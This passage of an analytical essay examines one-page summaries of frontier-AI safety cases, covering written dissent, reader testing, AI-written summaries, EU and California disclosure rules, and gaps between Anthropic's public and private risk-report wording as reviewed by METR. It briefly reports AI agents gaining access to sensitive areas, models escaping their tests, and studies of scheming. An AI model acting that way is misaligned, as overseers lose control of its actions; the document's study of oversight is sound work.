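The reviewer's conclusions should reach the board as a separate document. This could take the form of Bloomfield and Rushby's "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator gives the reasons for trusting a system and the conditions on its use. An invented example for the cyber-misuse case might read: "I do not accept claim C2.2. Past attacks went unnoticed for weeks, and one successful drill does not show how managers would act in a real emergency. I would reconsider after an unannounced exercise."

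An evaluator's statement is also a summary and can leave things out, and it is worth much less if the developer chose the evaluator. But a board that has both the statement and the safety-case summary can ask why a doubt appears in only one of them.

### Written dissent

According to *The Nimrod Review*, nobody at the handover meetings had the job of arguing that the work was unfinished. OpenAI has proposed giving somebody that job. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for deciding whether to continue training a frontier model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. This decision comes before the decision to release the model. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any such run continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

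*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Once the safety case is complete, a colleague writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

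Bu's wording leaves unclear whether the dissenter comes from another team or the same one. Someone from outside would be the better choice, because a teammate has probably absorbed the team's assumptions and may share its deadline.

To support this procedure, the guidelines also require that the safety case be open to internal oversight bodies and that auditors have enough access to verify it. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, a plan for pausing every affected run must start immediately. Senior leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The head of research holds a veto over runs that research staff want to carry out, which is awkward, though the other two veto-holders lessen that problem.

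Three vetoes are worth much more than one only if the people who hold them can spot different things. Suppose each leader has an even chance of noticing a serious flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices it is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

or almost 88%. But if all three read the same page and it omits the flaw, none of them is likely to notice it. The arithmetic assumes independence, and a shared summary removes it. It would help if each veto-holder read a different part of the full case, or if all of them received the dissent report along with the page.

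OpenAI's procedure tests the safety case, not the summary, so a dissenter might never see the swapped figures or the footnote. An organisation could extend it by reserving a few lines of the page for the dissenter's strongest objection, in their own words, followed by the team's answer. The writer of the cyber-misuse page could then not omit D2 if the dissenter thought it was the most serious doubt.

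There is little public evidence of how the procedure works in practice. Bu reports that OpenAI was putting the guidelines into effect in September and expected to revise them, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a dissent report or announced a veto since then. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), adds that the company had just paused training of its newest models after reports that AI agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly. OpenAI was evidently willing to stop a run, but the article does not link the pause to a dissent report or a veto.

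Dissent also depends on how managers treat the people who disagree. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a story from the *New York Times*, reports that two employees had e-mailed top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from their tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. A dissent report that the team must answer would have been harder to dismiss than an e-mail.

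In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, said they feared the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they had worked within the company's norms. OpenAI defended the dismissals, citing a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Whoever is right, a procedure that depends on frank criticism will suffer if staff believe criticism is dangerous.

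An assigned dissenter has some protection, because objecting is part of the job, but may be less persuasive. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups produced more and better ideas when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A manager choosing a dissenter should therefore look first for someone who already has doubts about the case.

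### Testing the page on readers

The most direct test of a summary is whether people make the same decision with it as they would with the full case. Medical researchers have come closest to running such tests. Systematic reviews, which combine all the trials of a treatment, are often more than a hundred pages long, and many now include a summary-of-findings table. The table has a row for each benefit and harm, showing its size and a rating of how certain the evidence is.

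Sarah Rosenbaum, Claire Glenton and Andrew Oxman tested these tables in two small randomised trials in 2010. In one, 33 people at a meeting of review authors and editors received a review with or without a table. Asked about one key result, 93% of those with the table answered correctly, compared with 44% of those without it. For another result, 87% and 11% answered correctly. People took an average of 90 seconds to find the key information with the table and 4 minutes without it.

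The design of the table also matters. In 2016 Alonso Carrasco-Labra and colleagues randomly assigned 290 users of systematic reviews to either the standard table, which had been in use for years, or a new format. The two groups did about equally well on three of seven questions, and the group with the new format did slightly better on two. On the other two, which concerned the difference in risk and the quality of the evidence, that group scored more than 60 percentage points higher.

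Summaries have not helped readers in every trial. Newton Opiyo and colleagues (2013) gave 65 health professionals in Kenya, who were preparing to write clinical guidelines, either full reviews or reviews with one of two kinds of summary. The summaries did not help them answer clinical questions correctly, although they found one of the formats clearer and more accessible. Asking readers whether a page is clear is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they understood.

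These trials mostly measured understanding and speed. They did not compare decisions made from only a summary with decisions made from only the full document, so they support using a one-page summary as a guide to the case more than as a replacement for it. The trials of spin in medical abstracts come closer to testing misleading summaries, but they compared two summaries with each other.

No comparable trial of a safety-case summary seems to exist. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues designed questions for decision-makers, but they have not yet tried them on anyone.

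Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that a decision-maker should make a small safety case about their own understanding. Its top-level claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D", given a stated body of material. The evidence comes from tests of five abilities, applied to the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision, and how the decision is framed. The decision-maker also lists anything they do not understand and says whether it matters. The researchers worked through the method for a fictional robotics company, with team members playing the roles.

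The five abilities adapt easily to a one-page summary. These questions for the board are invented:

| Ability | Question for a director who has read only the page |
|---|---|
| Explain | Why does the safety case not yet support release? |
| Reason | If updating the safety case took 2 days instead of 5, would that remove the main problem? |
| Predict | How long might an attack continue before the model went offline? |
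| Challenge | Which piece of evidence would you question first? |
| Revise | What result of a shutdown exercise would change your mind? |

The third question would test whether readers had noticed the caveat buried in the footnote. Directors who had missed it would answer "7 days" instead of "weeks". If most test readers answered "7 days", the writer would have to move the caveat, even if a reviewer had confirmed that it was on the page.

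Comparing decisions takes more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

readers, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that would approve the system. If 30% would approve it after reading the full case and 60% after reading the page, n is about 40. If the page raised approval only from 30% to 40%, n would be about 350. No board is that large. An experiment with six directors in each group could easily find no difference between a good page and a very misleading one.

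A smaller organisation can have each director write down a decision after reading the page, then decide again after hearing from a reviewer who has studied the whole case. Every change of mind points to something material that the page left out or failed to get across. This method will probably miss some omissions, because people tend to stick to a decision they have written down. It also takes up directors' time, which the page is meant to save, so it makes most sense for a decision that cannot be undone.

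The check also needs a standard for what counts as the right answer. People who have had a long briefing from an independent reviewer provide a better comparison than people given the full case, who may miss D2 somewhere in its 3,000 pages just as readers of a summary that omits it would. But even if the summary's readers give the same answers as the comparison group, the check won't reveal the gap about theft, because no group can learn from the safety case what its authors never considered.

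### Software as writer and checker

Language models can condense a long document in seconds, so people may be tempted to use them to write one-page safety-case summaries. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined the models' tendency to state broader conclusions than the original text does. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. A summary might turn a result about the patients in a trial into one about patients in general, change "was effective" to "is effective", or turn a finding into a recommendation.

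Three of the models, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies did not solve the problem.

Much more capable models have since replaced these, so the percentages don't show how often a current model makes the error. It is still worth testing for because it is particularly damaging in a safety case. Changing only a few words turns the test result "the model scored no higher than an apprentice on these tasks" into "the model is no more skilled than an apprentice", which the test can't establish.

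An organisation can test its own checking software by planting known errors in copies of a page that human reviewers have found faithful, then counting how many errors the software finds and how many correct sentences it wrongly flags. The errors should include altered numbers, missing conditions, exaggerated confidence and omitted doubts. A short test is weak evidence, because software that misses one error in ten would still find all of 30 planted errors about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042).

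False alarms matter less here than in most uses of such tools. On a page of 20 sentences, a tool that wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones will raise about one false alarm, which a person can check in minutes. It is therefore better to tune the tool to flag too much than too little.

Omissions are harder to check because the page leaves out nearly everything in the case, and a full list of them could run to thousands of items. A list of unresolved doubts makes the task manageable. The software looks for D1, D2, D3 and D4 and reports where each one appears on the page, or that it is missing. This would catch the missing D2, but not a doubt that nobody had recorded. Software could also look for buried caveats if given a rule, such as that every doubt must appear within two sentences of the claim it weakens. Test readers are needed to find out whether a director would notice the caveat.

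Language models can also review the safety case itself. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, included them in the models' instructions, and had four models review safety cases and similar arguments from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The reviews were often good enough to help a human reviewer, but the models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, and some comments were too general for a developer to act on. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

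Those models, too, date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would very likely do better. A more lasting limitation is that the experiment scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review could do well on all three while missing the most dangerous flaw in the case. Planting serious flaws in otherwise sound safety cases would be a more demanding test, and would also show whether a model could detect something missing from the case, such as the possibility of theft.

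The check will still need to be independent as models improve. If the same model helps to write the safety case, condenses it and then checks the result, a misunderstanding at the first stage may survive the other two. Using a different developer's model for the check should help, though two models trained on similar material can miss the same errors. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also worry that AI-generated documents can look coherent without anyone understanding them. In the past, a team showed that it understood the system by producing a good safety case. That no longer follows if software wrote the case, so whoever signs the summary should first answer questions like those in the table for directors, without the software's help.

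## What AI developers must publish and what they do publish

A reader needs both the summary and the full document to compare them. The developer of a frontier AI model always has both, but whether anyone outside the company does depends partly on the law and partly on what the developer agrees to share.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet those requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

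A signatory writes a framework describing how it manages risk across all its models, and a report on each model. The model report is close to a safety case, because it must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The European Commission's AI Office receives both documents unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions to the model report. It normally has the model report by the time the model goes on sale.

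The public gets summarised versions, from which signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken their safety or security measures. The published version of a model report must include "high-level descriptions" of the assessment's results and of the safeguards. It can leave out the conditions under which the justification would fail, although a board or a customer would want these more than almost anything else in the report.

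The duty to publish also has wide exceptions. Developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as" publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they need not publish one for a model that counts as at least as safe as one already assessed. The AI Office can compare each summary with the original, but the Code does not require it to do so or to tell readers what it finds.

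### California's SB 53

The main duties in SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. These summaries can appear in a longer document, such as the "system card" that usually accompanies a new model.

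Developers also use models internally before release, or without ever releasing them. The law requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate, confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. No state body routinely receives that information, but the attorney general, who alone can seek penalties under the law, could ask for it in an investigation. Employees who work on these risks may already have it, and the law protects them if they report a violation.

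These redaction rules apply to text that a developer removes from a document it publishes. They don't apply to what a summary leaves out, which can be nearly everything. In the cyber-misuse case, the developer could publish "a shutdown drill succeeded" and never mention D2, the doubt that managers would obey the shutdown plan. Because no text was redacted, the rules would not require the developer to explain the omission.

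A reader would then have to rely on SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. That ban should cover some half-truths, much as securities law does. But it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest writer could mislead the public without breaking the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes a similar duty to publish summaries. The state legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely.

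### An older rule for chemical plants

The EU's Seveso III Directive (2012), on major industrial hazards, requires the operator of a high-hazard chemical site to send a safety report to the authorities, and members of the public can ask to see the full report. If parts are confidential, they get an amended version, "for instance in the form of a non-technical summary". The amended version must include at least general information about the major-accident hazards and their potential effects on human health and the environment.

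The AI rules would be better with this minimum, because a summary could satisfy the European code by describing test results and safeguards without making clear what would happen to people if the safeguards failed.

| Rule | What the public gets | What the authorities get | Who can compare them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summarised framework and model reports, with exceptions | Both documents in full | The AI Office |
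| SB 53, released models | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | The published version | Staff, or the attorney general in an investigation |
| SB 53, internal use | Nothing | A confidential summary | Staff, or the attorney general in an investigation |
| Seveso III | The safety report on request, or an amended version | The full safety report | The safety authority |

Seveso's approach would not transfer completely to AI, because details of how a developer filters dangerous requests could help attackers anywhere, while the location of a plant's chlorine helps an attacker only at that plant.

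### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how an assessment can change between its private and public versions. The company publishes these reports under its own safety policy. This one ran to 186 pages and covered the period to 15 July. One section covered the risk that AI might automate AI research, so that models improve faster than people can make them safe.

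Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for this danger. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from extra computing power or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, the independent evaluator that reviewed this section of the report.

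In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a secondhand account that quotes from that version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

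METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

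That criticism is fair. "Not yet by a factor of 2" matches the central estimate, but it would have been just as true if the estimate had been 1.2, so readers can't tell from it how close the company is to its threshold. The public wording also left out Anthropic's doubt about whether it had already crossed the threshold. A faithful version would have been hardly any longer: "Our central estimate is just under 2, and we may already have passed it."

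Secrecy does not easily explain the difference. Anthropic could redact METR's review, yet the 1.97 figure appeared in November. The figure may have been more sensitive in August, but a competitor could learn very little from the words "we may already have passed it".

### Was the summary at fault, or the assessment?

The fault here was mostly in the summary, because the public version left out the doubt that the private version contained. In Anthropic's defence, it thought its estimate was probably too high, so "not yet" was its honest best guess.

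The underlying assessment may also have had a problem. The threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. A company whose central estimate is just below 2, and whose models are still improving, could reasonably expect to pass 2 soon. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The same reasoning might have led to the same conclusion in August.

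"A factor of 2" can also refer to different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the August claim as a comparison between the pace of Anthropic's research and what the pace would be without AI. The threshold compares progress with an earlier period. METR later estimated that by October progress was about twice the earlier rate, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Take the earlier rate as 1 and the new rate as 2. AI then contributes 0.8 of the increase, and progress without that contribution would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied the pace by

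2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

On those figures, Anthropic could truthfully report that AI had not doubled the speed of its research even though its progress had doubled. This calculation is approximate, because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period and the 80% is METR's subjective estimate. But a threshold expressed as a single number needs a definition next to it, whether in a one-page summary or a long report.

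Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, had clearer faults of both kinds. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which anyone comparing the summary with the responses could have caught. The assessment would have been weak even without this error, because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because evidence from elsewhere had since shown that the model could not automate research in key fields.

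In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Someone who saw only the rating would not know that Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

A full report can also disclose something that hardly anyone hears about. In Section 4 of its report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months, filters meant to stop models helping anyone to build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) argued that this was the most serious disclosure in the report. Press coverage in August mostly led with Anthropic's higher rating for the risk from misaligned models, so a reader who relied on the coverage would probably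 have missed the lapse.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger study, published on the same day as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its evaluators had access from 12 August to 29 October. According to Brinsa, they saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and interviewed researchers. They neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

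Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but had to keep some descriptions vague because clear ones would have revealed too much.

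The evidence that remained is noticeably weaker than the conclusion. Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is a composite of many test scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the public figures could reasonably believe that progress had barely accelerated. METR had reasons to think otherwise but could not publish them, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

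Each further summary can lose more of the original finding. The news agency AP (2026) reported in one sentence that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This omits the wide range and the restriction to well-specified tasks, and it changes the period of comparison. The full finding takes two sentences, which would fit in a one-page summary.

In a letter to a committee of the British Parliament on 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic broadly agreed with the findings. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, kept the phrase "well-specified tasks" and mentioned the "substantial uncertainty" about how much of the acceleration came from AI. The letter was a more faithful summary than AP's sentence, although White had more reason to soften the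 news.

### A DeepMind abstract and its missing premise

Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, published in 2025 as *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, has a different weakness. The researchers write in the abstract that a model that fails their tests is "almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm via scheming in real deployment".

In the body of the paper, that conclusion depends on the premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The abstract omits this premise, which outside reviewers later disputed, citing CrowdStrike and Knight Capital as counterexamples.

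The abstract therefore omits an important limit stated in the body. The omission matters because "almost certainly" expresses strong confidence, and the claim holds only if the premise does. No abstract can list every assumption, and abstracts are mainly for other researchers, who know to read on, but this one could have included "provided that human-level stealth under ordinary oversight is not enough to cause such harm". An executive who read only the abstract would then at least have known what to ask.

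### The case for redaction

Anthropic said it redacted text from a pilot risk report if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it was commercially sensitive and Anthropic thought the benefit to the public was too small to justify publishing it (Anthropic, 2025).

The risk of misuse is the stronger of the two reasons to withhold information, and it is why the public's page in the cyber-misuse case leaves out the monitoring details. Readers lose some evidence, but publishing those details could make the safety case less true.

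Claims of commercial secrecy are harder to assess because the developer benefits if they are accepted. Anthropic also gives a safety reason for its redactions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Publishing them would be a mistake if fast progress is itself the danger. But the same argument makes the evidence more important to outsiders, who are being asked to trust a company with something it considers too powerful to disclose.

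Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offers an alternative to publication, in which evaluators get deep access to the company's information and then share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with everyone else. This works better than asking the public to trust the developer alone, but readers still depend on a few evaluators whose reports the developer can redact.

### The case for publishing the evidence

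Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, set out the main objection to this arrangement six weeks before METR's heavily redacted report appeared. There are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict involves difficult scientific judgements. Other scientists need the evidence to make their own judgements.

Cotra gives three reasons for publishing as much of it as possible. Competitors could learn which safety measures work, since public documents are the main way they learn about one another's practices. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less than company employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

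The last of these matters most for summaries. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers cannot tell a careful investigation from a superficial one. Cotra accepts that developers will redact some intellectual property and that no investigation will achieve perfect transparency.

A developer can also show unpublished evidence in confidence to somebody with a public duty. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee White wrote to, had asked on 27 November for the unredacted METR report. White refused but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity may justify withholding material from publication but "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

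Byrne has the better argument, because White's letter explains why competitors should not see the evidence but not why a committee couldn't keep it secret. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks or every other parliament asking for the same thing. The committee would also need technical advisers to make much use of the material. Those are reasons to set conditions on access, such as a reading room and a named list of readers.

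American legislators have stronger tools, such as the subpoena. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A company that expects a subpoena might share less with evaluators, so a standing arrangement for confidential access would probably be better than occasional subpoenas.

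### What a reviewer can tell readers about redactions

Near the top of its reports, METR states whether the redacted information matters, which helps readers who can't see it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. The acceleration study says that Anthropic had redacted most of the most informative evidence, which should make a reader much more cautious.

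The statement should also describe the reviewer's position. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They also described the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal risk report, so readers know not to treat it as an investigation of the underlying evidence.

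A statement about redactions can be misleading if it doesn't cover evidence that a report only summarizes. When METR's evaluators reviewed the February risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), they had no specific redactions to comment on, but Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence that the report only summarized. Saying "Nothing important was redacted" would have been true but quite misleading. SB 53 has the same gap.

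A reviewer therefore needs to determine whether the withheld material, redacted or never published, mattered to their conclusion, and whether someone with only the public version would have good reason to reach the same conclusion. For METR's acceleration study, the withheld evidence clearly mattered, and someone who sees only the public figures has much more reason for doubt than METR had.

An invented statement for the public page in the cyber-misuse case might read: "An outside reviewer read the full case, including the monitoring details left out here. Those details do not change the reviewer's conclusion that the developer has not shown it could meet the 7-day limit." If the details did change the conclusion, the reviewer should say in which direction. The reviewer could do this without revealing a trade secret by writing, "The withheld evidence makes the risk look higher than this page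 suggests."

The developer should not be able to redact this statement. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, a reviewer's name could appear on a page the reviewer knew was misleading.

### The auditors due by 31 December

Most of these arrangements have been voluntary. Anthropic's policy lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one by the time the August report came out. METR's reviews followed later in the year.

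Outside scrutiny is becoming more regular. In September Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October it began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and it is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

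The commitment remains voluntary, and the companies will choose their auditors a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. An auditor of internal controls might also check only whether staff followed the company's procedures, and Anthropic could have followed every procedure in August and still published "not yet by a factor of 2".

An auditor with proper access will need to read the private version of each risk report anyway, so comparing it with the public version would add little extra work. The companies could require this comparison in the contracts they sign this month and let the auditor publish the result.
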